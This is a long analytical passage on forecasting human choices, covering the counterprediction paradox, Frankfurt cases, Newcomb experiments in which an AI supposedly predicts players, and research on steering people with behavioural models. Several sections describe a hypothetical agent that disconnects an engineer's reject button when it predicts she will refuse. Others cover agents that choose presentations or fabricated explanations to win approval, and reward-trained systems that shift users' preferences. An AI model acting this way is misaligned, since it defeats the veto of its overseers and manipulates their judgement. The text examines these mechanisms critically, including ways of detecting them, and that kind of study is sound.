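So far the engineer hasn't seen the file. Forecasters who have to tell someone what they predict that person will do face a limit that doesn't apply if they keep the forecast secret. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the forecast "green" and green when given the forecast "red". Such a box is easy to build and breaks no deterministic law. But no forecaster can give it a correct forecast, however much they know and however fast they calculate. If *x* is the announced forecast, with 0 for red and 1 for green, the box's output is 1 − *x*. A correct forecast would require *x* = 1 − *x*, which has no solution when *x* has to be 0 or 1.

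The philosopher Michael Scriven raised the same difficulty about people in 1965. In his version, the person has the same information as the forecaster, works out the forecast without being told it, and does the opposite. From 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, made an argument about belief. In his example, adapted here to the engineer, a scientist has a complete description of her brain that implies she will approve. If she came to believe the description, her brain would change and the description might no longer fit. So the scientist can be right to believe it, as long as he doesn't tell her, but she would not be mistaken if she refused to believe it.

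A forecast avoids this problem if it is hidden from the engineer, as it is in Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between boxes. Suppose a forecaster seals a note reading "she will see the card and reject" in an envelope, then shows the engineer a card reading "approve". The note could be right every time, even if the card is always wrong. The engineer can therefore defy any forecast she sees and still be predictable to someone who knows how contrary she is.

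The box with two lights can also defy a prediction, so defiance doesn't prove that a person is free. Ismael thinks the puzzle reveals something about determinism, because past events fix a later one only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and no forecaster inside the world could gather enough information to be sure of that. But *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism and gives compatibilists no support. An operator can leave this dispute open. It matters more to her that she can take a forecast into account only if she sees it. An engineer who sees "97% likely to approve" beside a dangerous step might well stop and reread it.

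A person who sees a forecast of her own action and tries to defy it may still fulfil it. In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), Alvin Goldman tells a story, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), about finding a library book on his own life. The book is right about his childhood and about what he is doing as he reads it. He turns to an entry for 18 minutes later, finds "He is reading this sentence," and decides to refute the book by not reading that sentence at that time. Then he gets lost in an old memory. At 3:21, thinking the entry was for 3:19, he opens the book to confirm that he has refuted it. He reads the sentence and sees that the entry is for 3:21.

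Goldman argued that a determined world in which people read forecasts of their own acts could look very much like ours. The book's predictions come true because they already account for how its reader will react to them, including his bad memory for times. Another reader who wrote down "3:21" and left the building would have made that entry false, so a true book about her would have to leave it out.

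### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1954, three researchers studied whether a public forecast about a group could allow for its own effects. Herbert Simon considered voters who read polls, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered buyers and sellers who read economic forecasts, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They found that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast will come true after everyone has read it.

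Suppose that a company's staff are choosing between supplier A and supplier B, and that some of them dislike following the crowd. If a forecaster publishes the prediction that a share *p* will choose A, the share who do so is

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

If a forecaster publishes 0.6, only 50% of the staff choose A. If she publishes 0.5, 55% do. To be right, she needs a fixed point, a number that the formula returns unchanged. Setting *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p* gives 1.5*p* = 0.8, so *p* is about 0.533. If she publishes 0.533, about 53.3% of the staff choose A, although they have all read the forecast and some have reacted against it.

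A fixed point exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the response jump. The gap *f*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0, because no share is below 0, and it can't be positive at *p* = 1, because no share is above 1, so it must be zero at some *p* from 0 to 1. In a real group the shares move in steps of one person, so the forecast may be off by a small rounding error. The contrary box has no fixed point because its output can only be 0 or 1 and jumps from one to the other. A single contrary person could have a fixed point if her *chance* of approving changed smoothly with the forecast, but then the forecaster would be announcing a probability and not what she will do.

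Correctly announcing a forecast of 0.533 doesn't take away anyone's vote. But the forecaster can gain power if there are several fixed points. Suppose the staff prefer to follow the crowd, so that 10% choose A after any forecast up to 0.4, 90% choose it after any forecast of 0.6 or more, and the share rises steadily in between. Then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be self-fulfilling, meaning they would come true because people respond to them, but they would lead the company to different suppliers. The forecaster could decide the result by choosing which of the two to publish, and the forecast would be accurate either way.

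### A forecaster on standby

Relatively late in the debate, philosophers began to question the premise that a person acts freely only if she could have done something else. Harry Frankfurt attacked a version of it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to do a certain thing and is excellent at judging what people are about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make sure that Jones does it anyway. Otherwise he will do nothing. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts.

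In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Black is a neurosurgeon who wants Smith dead. He has put a device in Mary Jones's brain that will make her kill Smith if she seems about to decide not to. She kills him on her own, and the device never activates. It seems she couldn't have done otherwise, yet most commentators agree that she is responsible and acted freely. If they are right, a person can act freely without having an alternative.

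Some critics of the case point out that Jones did have one small alternative, which was to show the sign that triggers the device. John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives flickers of freedom, and philosophers disagree about whether they are substantial enough to matter. David Widerker and others question how Black can know what Jones will decide. If the sign he relies on determines her decision, someone who thinks determinism rules out freedom won't agree that she acted freely. If the sign is only a good clue, she still has an alternative, because she could decide the other way after Black has chosen not to act. The second possibility is the realistic one for a machine, because its forecasts are estimates.

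Linda Zagzebski notes another difference. Black would interfere if Jones were about to choose differently, whereas a being that only foreknows would not interfere in any circumstances. Defenders of foreknowledge, such as David Hunt, think this makes it even less of a threat. Frankfurt held Jones responsible because Black's arrangements "could have been subtracted from the situation" without changing what happened or why. The same is true of an unused forecast. If the agent's forecast were removed, the engineer would see the same step in the same words and give the same answer for the same reasons. If the agent used the forecast to choose the wording, removing it might change her answer.

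### A veto that works only when nobody needs it

Suppose the engineer's agent plays the part of Black. When it forecasts that she will approve a step, it leaves her reject button connected. When it forecasts that she will reject a step it is set on carrying out, it disconnects the button, and the step goes ahead whatever she presses. For a year, she happens to approve every step the agent is set on, each time after careful thought, so it never disconnects the button and nobody notices that it could.

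On Frankfurt's account of motives, she has lost nothing so far, since each approval came from a desire she was content to act on. The same is true on Gerald Dworkin's early account, because nothing has interfered with how she came to endorse her motives. She also seems to meet the condition in his later account, as she can still stop and ask why she approves so much. These accounts all concern how she decides, which the arrangement has not affected.

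Joseph Raz's conditions for autonomy are harder to apply. Nobody has manipulated her, so she seems to keep her independence. But Raz also requires an adequate range of options, and for these steps only one option would take effect. One could reply that she had other options in every case that arose, because the button was connected each time. That is true, but the button was connected only because she never wanted to use it.

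On Philip Pettit's account, she is dominated from the first day if his conditions about aware agents and important choices are met. She is like the person in his example who walks through open doors that a doorkeeper could close. Her careful approvals don't help, because she gets her way only as long as she wants what the agent wants.

Whether or not she is autonomous, she lacks control over these steps, because she can't stop one by deciding to. List's questions help show where she lacks it. Her intention still controls her finger, since she would not have pressed "approve" without meaning to, but it doesn't control what happens on the server, because the backups would have gone anyway. She would probably not notice this, as every result matched what she expected.

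In this arrangement, more accurate forecasts leave her with less control. Suppose in the following year she decides to reject 100 of the steps the agent is determined to take. If it predicts 60 of those rejections, the other 40 still take effect. If it predicts 95, only five do. But she loses control only because the button can be disconnected. If someone repaired the wiring so that the button always worked, all 100 rejections would take effect, even if the agent had predicted every one.

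### The 30% test and the brain studies

Mitelut and colleagues suggest a "Turing-like" test for human agency that measures only how accurately an AI system can forecast a person's future choices. Once accuracy reaches a certain level, such as more than 30%, they propose that the system "can be said to preempt human agency". They present much of this as open questions and admit that it isn't clear what passing would imply. They expect the forecasts to improve as systems combine records of behaviour with measurements of the body and, eventually, the brain. By their count, the number of single neurons that researchers could record at once doubled every 7.4 years between the 1950s and the 2010s, and they extrapolate that recording 0.1% to 1% of the neurons in the human cortex may be possible by 2050.

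Part of their case comes from experiments that seem to detect a decision before the person is aware of it. Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the best known of these in 1983. Volunteers watched a dot circle a clock face and flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, whereas the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it.

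Libet's experiment didn't forecast anything, so it has no accuracy figure, even though many readers took its result to mean that the brain had decided about a third of a second before the person knew. The readiness potential is too faint to see reliably in a single trial, so the researchers averaged about 40 movements, lined up by the moment each began. This average can't show how often the same build-up occurs without a movement following it.

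*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported forecasts of simple choices from brain activity. Fourteen people lay in a scanner and pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they liked. A program trained on patterns of activity at the front of the brain picked the correct hand about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The informative activity appeared up to seven seconds before people reported deciding, or up to about ten seconds before once the delay in the scanner's signal is taken into account. In a 2013 study by some of the same researchers, people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and the accuracy was again close to 60%.

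These results easily pass a 30% test, but so would random guessing between two options, which is right half the time. An accuracy of 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to certainty: (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. One would also expect this accuracy if the early activity merely biased a decision that the person had yet to make.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered an explanation of the readiness potential that involves no early decision. They suggested that when nothing prompts a person to move at any particular moment, the timing depends partly on random fluctuations in the brain. In their model, a quantity *x* changes over each short interval Δ*t* by

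Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

where *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *k* makes *x* leak away. The person moves soon after *x* crosses a threshold. Since the push is too weak to reach the threshold alone, the crossing usually happens when the noise has drifted upwards. A researcher who lines up many movements and averages backwards from them will see a smooth rise, because she has selected the stretches in which *x* happened to climb. During most of that rise nothing has settled that the person will move.

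To test this, the researchers sometimes interrupted volunteers with a click and asked them to press as fast as they could. The clicks came at random so that nobody could prepare for them. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow drift in the brain signal that resembled the readiness potential, as the model predicts if *x* was already close to the threshold. The model concerns when people move, not which button they choose, so it doesn't directly explain the scanner results, but it weakens the claim that Libet had recorded the brain making a decision in advance.

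Better recordings might make these predictions much more accurate, but a fixed accuracy threshold would still be the wrong test. Thirty per cent accuracy is worse than chance for a yes-or-no decision, and better than LongNAP achieved when predicting someone's next action on her phone. A program that always predicted "yes" would also pass if the engineer approves most steps. Correcting for chance would fix these problems, but it wouldn't separate her careful morning approvals from her careless evening ones, because the agent could predict both equally well.

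Pre-empting someone's decision means acting before she does, so that her decision no longer settles the matter. A program that foresees the engineer's every answer but still leaves the decisions to her is not pre-empting them. Pre-emption doesn't require an accurate forecast either, since a program that deletes the backups without asking her has pre-empted her decision even if it guessed wrongly what she would choose. The measurement Mitelut and colleagues propose could still serve as a warning, because a system that predicts its operator well is better able to act in her place. To find out whether it has done so, someone would have to check what happens when she says no.

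## Do people choose differently when they think a machine has predicted them?

The forecast in the agent's file can't affect the engineer's decisions while she doesn't know it exists. Suppose a colleague tells her that the agent forecast her answer last night, but doesn't say what the forecast was. She can't deliberately defy a forecast she hasn't read, but knowing it exists might still change her decision. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* by giving people Newcomb's problem with real money at stake.

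### A sure dollar

Each participant chose between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only B. Box A always contained $1. The researchers told her that an AI system had already predicted her choice. Box B contained $3 if the system had predicted that she would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. She didn't learn the prediction until she had chosen, and her choice couldn't change what was in the box.

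| | System predicted "only B" | System predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the system predicted, taking both boxes pays $1 more. Causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would bring about, therefore recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory judges an option by how well things will probably turn out for someone who chooses it. On this view, taking only B is evidence that the system predicted it, and so that B is full. If *p* is the probability that the prediction matches her choice, taking only B has an expected payoff of 3*p*. Taking both pays $1 if the prediction is right and $4 if it is wrong, so its expected payoff is

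*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Taking only B is better when 3*p* > 4 − 3*p*, which means that *p* has to be above two thirds.

Robert Nozick published the best-known version of the problem in 1969. In it, one box holds $1,000 and the other may hold $1 million. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows that the threshold falls to 0.5005 with those amounts. Decision theorists still disagree about what to do. Neal argues for taking both boxes in any version that could be set up with present technology. In a 2020 survey cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 40% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 31% favoured taking one. So a participant who leaves the dollar behind is not clearly irrational, although she always gets a dollar less than she could have.

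### What the words "AI system" did

In the first of Naito and Shirado's four studies, 100 people saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and were told that an AI system would predict their choice. Another 100 saw a spinning wheel that filled or emptied box B at random. In the AI group, 41 people took only box B, compared with 26 in the random group. The researchers had programmed the robot to answer "only B" every time, so it made no actual prediction. The 41 people who took only box B received $3, but could have had $4 by taking both boxes.

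The second study had 601 participants. Some of them first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought and how they felt about luck and regret. Its instructions were to make them feel understood, describe their personality and finish by claiming to know what they would do, without saying what. Of these people, 42.0% took only box B, compared with 45.0% of those who only read that an AI system had made a prediction and 15.3% in both random groups. The conversation seems to have added nothing to the effect of reading that an AI had made a prediction.

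In the two studies combined, about 43% of people took only box B with AI, compared with 18% without. The odds ratio is 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Odds are the share of people who took only box B divided by the share who didn't, so people were less than 3.39 times as likely to make that choice with AI. Naito and Shirado put the lost earnings at between 10.7% and 42.9% of what people would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes. The range is wide because taking both boxes could earn either $4 or $1, and a lost dollar is a larger share of the smaller amount.

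In the third study, 303 people read three stories, with no money at stake. In one, a job candidate has finished her interviews with company XYZ, which makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. XYZ has already made its decision when company ABC invites her to an interview. Declining the invitation corresponds to taking only box B. Across the stories, people made the equivalent choice in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI system had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The effect was significantly larger with a human expert than with AI, so it isn't specific to machines.

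These answers are harder to interpret than the choices for money. One participant said they wouldn't want to work for a company that used AI to guess whether candidates were interviewing elsewhere. Someone who accepts ABC's interview for that reason is avoiding the company that used AI, so her choice tells us little about how she reasons about predictions.

An operator such as the engineer could be in the candidate's position. Suppose her company pays a one-off bonus to staff who the agent predicts won't request a manual inspection of its work, and has already decided who will get it. Requesting an inspection can't cost her the bonus. But if she reasons like a candidate who declines the second interview, she may skip a check she was free to make.

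### Beliefs that don't explain the choice

After choosing, but before seeing what was in box B, participants in the second study estimated how often the system would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimate was about 50 in the random groups. In the AI groups it was 62.1 without the chat and 62.9 with it, so they believed to some extent that the system could predict them. But both averages are below two thirds, the accuracy at which the two options have equal expected payoffs. At *p* = 0.62, the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking only B and $2.14 for taking both. Someone with the average belief should therefore take both boxes, even if she treats her choice as evidence of what the system predicted.

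Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in either AI group between the estimates of people who took only box B and those of people who took both boxes. If the people who took only box B had held much stronger beliefs than the average, their estimates should have been higher.

They attribute the choices to "predictive binding". A person anticipates what she will do, assumes the system has predicted it, and then does it. This seems to leave her with two possible outcomes, a full box B alone or an empty box B with the dollar, and she picks the first. On this account, people who take only box B may differ from the others in "internal coherence", the extent to which they expect their action to match the one they anticipated.

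However, Naito and Shirado did not measure internal coherence directly. Because each person chose only once, they estimated a single value for the AI groups and another for the random groups, using the same choices they wanted to explain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates were 0.68 with AI and 0.44 without. They estimated an 82.6% probability that the value is higher with AI, which they acknowledge isn't decisive.

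Their formulas suggest why the data can't settle the matter. With no coherence, taking only B is worth $1 less than taking both. With full coherence, the difference in its favour is

3*p* − (4 − 3*p*) = 6*p* − 4

At *p* = 0.5 this is also −$1, so choices in the random groups, where the average belief was about 0.5, provide very little information about coherence. At *p* = 0.62 it is −$0.28, so for someone with the average belief, full coherence makes the choice nearly even but still doesn't favour box B. The model can account for people who take only B because it treats choices as noisy, meaning that people sometimes pick the option with the lower expected payoff.

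Some participants' explanations fit the theory. One assumed that the AI was highly accurate and decided to "commit fully to Box B". Another had talked to the chatbot, thought it would classify her as cautious, and "tried to do the opposite of what the AI would expect". But if the AI had classified her as cautious, it would have predicted that she would take both boxes and left box B empty, so her plan would not have got her $3. The plan makes sense only if she wanted to defy the prediction or misunderstood the game.

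A version of Newcomb's problem that Neal discusses helps explain what went wrong. The forecaster asks the contestant only whether she is a philosophy student. She is, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the million isn't there. Her choice then gives no further evidence about the box, so even under evidential decision theory she should take both. The same is true of a participant who thinks she can guess the forecast from her conversation with a chatbot. Naito and Shirado quote such answers as examples, so it is unclear how common they were, but their results combine people who tried to defy the forecast with people who tried to fit it.

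The experiments provide good evidence that the AI label changed what people chose, but much weaker evidence of why. The reason matters for autonomy because someone who takes only box B after concluding that her choice is good evidence of what it contains is acting on a reason of her own, and one many philosophers would endorse, while someone who vaguely feels that taking only B will fill it is acting on a mistake. Naito and Shirado suggest that people may come to experience such choices as less fully their own, but they didn't measure participants' sense of agency.

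### A program from MIT

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, ran a similar experiment in which 40 people faced Newcomb's problem after several dozen other games. According to the instructions, which Neal reproduces, a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted whether they would take both boxes or only box B. Box A contained 20 points. Box B contained 250 if the program had predicted that they would take only B, and none otherwise. Participants were also told that 92% of people who chose only B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist, but 65% of participants took only box B.

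If they believed those figures and treated their choice as evidence of what had been predicted, they would expect an average of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points from taking only B and 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 from taking both. Naito and Shirado's participants read no such figures, and on average their own estimates favoured taking both, but over 40% of them still took only B. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the forecaster were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks he was wrong. Naito and Shirado's results give Neal some support, because Nozick's larger prize makes taking one box look far better at that accuracy than their prize does.

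Neal's criticisms of the 1992 experiment include its false claim about accuracy, its stakes of around a dollar and how little time people spent thinking. Naito and Shirado made no claim about accuracy, but no system forecast anything in their studies either, and their bonus was at most $4 for a session of about 15 minutes. They did add random groups for comparison. Shafir and Tversky's participants all read about the same program, so it is hard to say how many of the 65% were responding to the supposed prediction and how many would have left box A behind anyway.

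Shafir and Tversky attributed the choice to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something they know is already settled. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* proposes instead that people tend to treat two things as causally connected when they are very strongly correlated. Its two experiments used an imaginary machine that had made two million predictions without error. In the first, 84 of 99 people (84.8%) turned down a sure $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, only 31 of 92 (33.7%) did.

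The experiments differed in three ways. The second description added that the machine collected its information before the person arrived, which made it harder to suppose that her choice could affect the past. The comprehension questions in the first experiment covered only cases in which the machine was right, and those in the second also covered cases in which it was wrong. The participants also came from a different recruitment website. The paper attributes most of the difference in results to the questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and most people still took one box. In each experiment, about 71% of recruits failed the checks or didn't follow the instructions, so the samples are rather select.

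Changes in presentation therefore shifted the result by 51 percentage points, twice the difference between Naito and Shirado's AI and random groups, so their figure of 43% isn't a reliable estimate of how many people generally defer to a forecast. The difference between their groups is better evidence, because they assigned people at random and gave both groups the same payoffs. Because presentation matters this much, a simple notice telling the engineer that she keeps her bonus if she requests an inspection, even though the agent predicted that she wouldn't, might be enough to make her request it.

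### How a fixed forecast became more accurate

In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, people played the game for five rounds and saw the prediction, their own choice and the payoff after each round. For 100 participants the system predicted "only B" every time, and for 101 it predicted "both" every time. Nobody told them that the predictions were fixed. Over the five rounds, the share of predictions that matched people's choices rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

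The prediction was only partly self-fulfilling. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% in the group for whom the system always predicted "both". In the other group it fell slightly, from about 53% to 49%, as inferred from the overall figures.

The payoffs can explain the rise without predictive binding. When the system always predicts "both", box B is always empty, so anyone who takes only B gets nothing. After a round or two, many people will take the dollar because they have learned that B pays nothing, even though the system has learned nothing about them. If the engineer saw only that the system's forecasts of her were improving, she might well conclude that it was learning about her.

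The behaviour of the group whose box B was always full is harder to explain by simple learning. Taking both boxes would have earned them $4 every time, yet there was no significant move towards doing so. One possible reason is that a person who took only B in every round would have received $3 and seen a correct prediction each time. She could not have learned from her own rounds that the system made the same prediction for everyone, or that she could have had another dollar.

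In the final round, 30.6% of the group with the empty box still took only B, compared with 15.3% in the random groups of the second study. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that belief in the system can survive repeated failure. That may be right for some people, but the comparison is between a fifth choice in one study and a single choice in another. The share had also fallen from over 50% in the first round, and five rounds are too few to show where it would have stopped falling.

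### Doing the opposite

People sometimes respond to a prediction about their choices by choosing differently. One likely motive is what psychologists call reactance, an unpleasant state people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom. It pushes them to reassert that freedom, often by doing the opposite of what is expected. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues that seems to show reactance. Participants took a personality test and then chose between pairs of card designs. They made more choices contrary to the predictions when the researchers said the test could predict their choices with medium or high accuracy than when the researchers said its accuracy was low. The claims about accuracy were false, and participants received the same payment whatever they chose.

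Gorny and colleagues used real forecasts from a model trained on roughly 15,700 past decisions in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The model predicted from basic demographic facts whether someone would give a quarter of the money or less, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. One group of participants saw their forecast before deciding, a second group didn't, and a third saw it only if an earlier participant, acting as an overseer, had approved the model.

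Seeing the forecast didn't make people significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, though they tended to give somewhat less within it. Participants who scored high on a reactance questionnaire did depart from the range, by giving less. Gorny and colleagues call the possible result a "self-defying prophecy", a forecast that becomes less accurate because people have seen it.

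Giving less also leaves a person with more money, so it is hard to separate defiance from self-interest. Someone who wanted only to prove the model wrong could often have given more than it predicted. Giving fell most when the human overseer had withheld the forecast. Those participants did not know what the model had predicted, so they must have been reacting to something other than the prediction itself, perhaps to the overseer's decision to withhold it.

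People may have reacted differently in the dictator game than in Newcomb's problem because they could see the forecast and nothing of value depended on it, so they had no reason to prefer one prediction over another. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is hidden, and everyone would like the system to have predicted "only B". The engineer with a bonus at stake is in a situation closer to Newcomb's problem. If the agent simply displayed its forecast beside each step, her situation would be closer to the dictator game, where the results suggest that seeing the forecast usually wouldn't reverse her decision.

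A designer who knew which operators were prone to reactance could exploit it. If one of these operators was undecided about a step, showing her a forecast that she would probably reject it might lead her to approve it. The designer would then have got the approval, even though the forecast was wrong.

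## How can a model of someone's choices be used to steer them?

A program can use its model of the engineer to search for the presentation she is most likely to approve, as in the example of the 40 backups. A designer who wants her approval doesn't have to show her a forecast.

### From forecasting to searching

Steering of this kind takes two steps. The system first learns from records of what people saw and what they chose. If *h* is the history of what a person has seen and done so far, and *x* is what she sees next, the model estimates the probability of each choice *y*:

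*q*(*y* | *h*, *x*)

The system then picks a goal *g*, the choice it wants her to make, and searches the set *X* of things it is able to show her:

best *x* = arg max *q*(*g* | *h*, *x*), for *x* in *X*

"Arg max" means the value of *x* that makes *q* largest. For the engineer's agent, *g* is "approve" and *X* contains every way of presenting the step. If the goal is to get many such choices over a long session, the system maximises their expected total instead. It may then choose a presentation that leads to a refusal now but several approvals later, because everything it shows the engineer becomes part of *h*.

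The search depends on how the model's predictions differ between inputs, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure. Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 probability that the engineer will approve a step, however it is presented. It may forecast her decisions very well, but the search can't use it to choose a presentation. A model whose probabilities are all 0.1 too low forecasts less accurately but still ranks the presentations correctly, so it would be more useful for steering her. A model can learn that ranking only from records in which the presentation varied.

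### Networks trained to steer players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system and tested it on people. They first trained a small neural network to imitate how people play a game. They then froze that network and used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, to train a second network to steer it. They used the imitation because training on live players would have taken far too many games. Human volunteers played against the second network only after it had been trained.

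| Task | What the steering network controlled | People used to train the imitator | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | Which squares would pay on each trial | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square on 70% of trials, against 50% for equal choice |
| Press a key for one shape but not for another | The order of the shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
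| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 and 155 | The partner earned more, or the two players' earnings were closer, depending on the goal |

In the task with the squares, the network had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give the target more rewards. But players saw only the result for the square they picked. In simulated games, the network placed the target's rewards on trials when the imitator was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards on trials when the imitator was unlikely to choose that one. As a result, the players rarely found out that both squares were rewarded equally often. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and tended to switch back on the next trial, so the network put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

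This is a clear case of a system being able to steer choices because it could predict them. The network had to predict which square a player was about to pick in order to hide a reward under the other one. Its success also depended on modeling the right kind of player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another steering network on a standard learning formula instead of human data. Against a model that imitates people, this network got the target choice on 58.1% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the one trained on human data.

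The network achieved 70% with real players, down from 76.4% with their imitator. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also acknowledge that a steering network can push players into situations the original records don't cover, where the imitator's forecasts are poor. Choosing inputs with an arg max makes this worse, because it favours inputs the model overestimates as well as inputs that work.

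In the task with the shapes, the network needed no information about individual players. The shape that called for no response appeared on 10% of 350 trials, and the network moved more of these trials towards the end, when people make more mistakes. It couldn't move them all there because a cluster would have made players more alert. The increase from 9.5 to 11.7 errors is about 23%.

In the investment task, a player received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some to a partner. The amount she sent tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network to play the partner. When trained to maximise the partner's earnings, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. When trained to equalise earnings, it also built up trust early, but then repaid enough to keep the two totals close. The method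 works whether or not the player would approve of the goal.

### Explanations chosen for their effect

Later work applied the method to people making decisions with advice from an AI, which is closer to the engineer's situation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), people made judgments such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. Each person saw an AI recommendation and an explanation, which gave scores for how much each fact had supposedly counted.

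For each of four tasks, Li and Yin trained a model to predict people's decisions, using 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 participants. The models predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. To create "explanations" of an AI's recommendations, Li and Yin started with random scores and adjusted them step by step to make a target decision more likely. They required only that the scores add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. They never consulted the AI, so the "explanations" contained no information about how it had reached its recommendations.

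In one experiment, the explanations were altered to steer participants toward answering "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman. Participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions in the income and reoffending tasks on one measure of fairness, and in a task about biased text on another. In a second experiment, the explanations were altered to steer participants toward the answer most likely to be correct, and participants became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. A rough model trained on about a thousand decisions was enough to produce both effects.

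Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as genuine ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could compare the two. The engineer would also have no genuine explanations for comparison if her agent had always chosen its explanations this way.

The same search works on whole conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to change people's opinions on British political issues. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.32 percentage points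 more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. Commercial models gained only about 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

### When shifting a preference pays better than satisfying it

In these experiments, a researcher chose the goal. A system can also learn to steer people without anyone designing it to, if its training rewards their later approval and its actions can change what they approve of.

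Suppose the agent proposes two steps in sequence, and the engineer rates each proposal from 0 to 10. Training favours the behaviour that earns the highest total. At first she prefers full explanations, rating them 6 and one-line summaries 4. But if she accepts a one-line summary and nothing goes wrong, she comes to enjoy the speed, and from then on she rates summaries 10 and full explanations 3.

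| The agent sends | Ratings she actually gives | By her original preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full explanations | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Two one-line summaries | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 | 20 |

The summaries earn the higher total, and mixing the two formats earns less than sending only one. An agent trained on her ratings would learn to send summaries she dislikes because this makes her easier to please, even if nobody gave it the goal of changing her.

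The shift might also fail. If it happens with probability *c*, and the agent returns to full explanations when it doesn't, the expected total is

4 + 10*c* + 6(1 − *c*) = 10 + 4*c*

This is more than 12 only if *c* is above one half. This plan requires the agent to learn how her preferences are likely to change, as well as what she would choose today.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model systems that can change what a person wants. In their model, the rule that scores an outcome changes along with the person. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and every later one scores 100. The system only breaks even over two steps, but over any longer period its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender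 systems trained to maximise long-term clicks have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A natural remedy is to make the system look only one step ahead. In the engineer's case, it would send a full explanation, since 6 is more than 4. But a short-sighted system can still change people by accident. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they watched. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed their tastes towards the same point, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly.

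Their remedy also uses a predictive model of users. Before releasing a new recommender, a company would simulate how it would change people's preferences and compare this with how those preferences would drift if people saw random items. The company would then investigate large departures from that drift or penalize them during training. In the simulations, a recommender trained with this penalty avoided the most suspicious shifts and still kept users engaged. So a model of people's choices can also help detect steering. The researchers noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much real recommenders shift preferences in unwanted ways.

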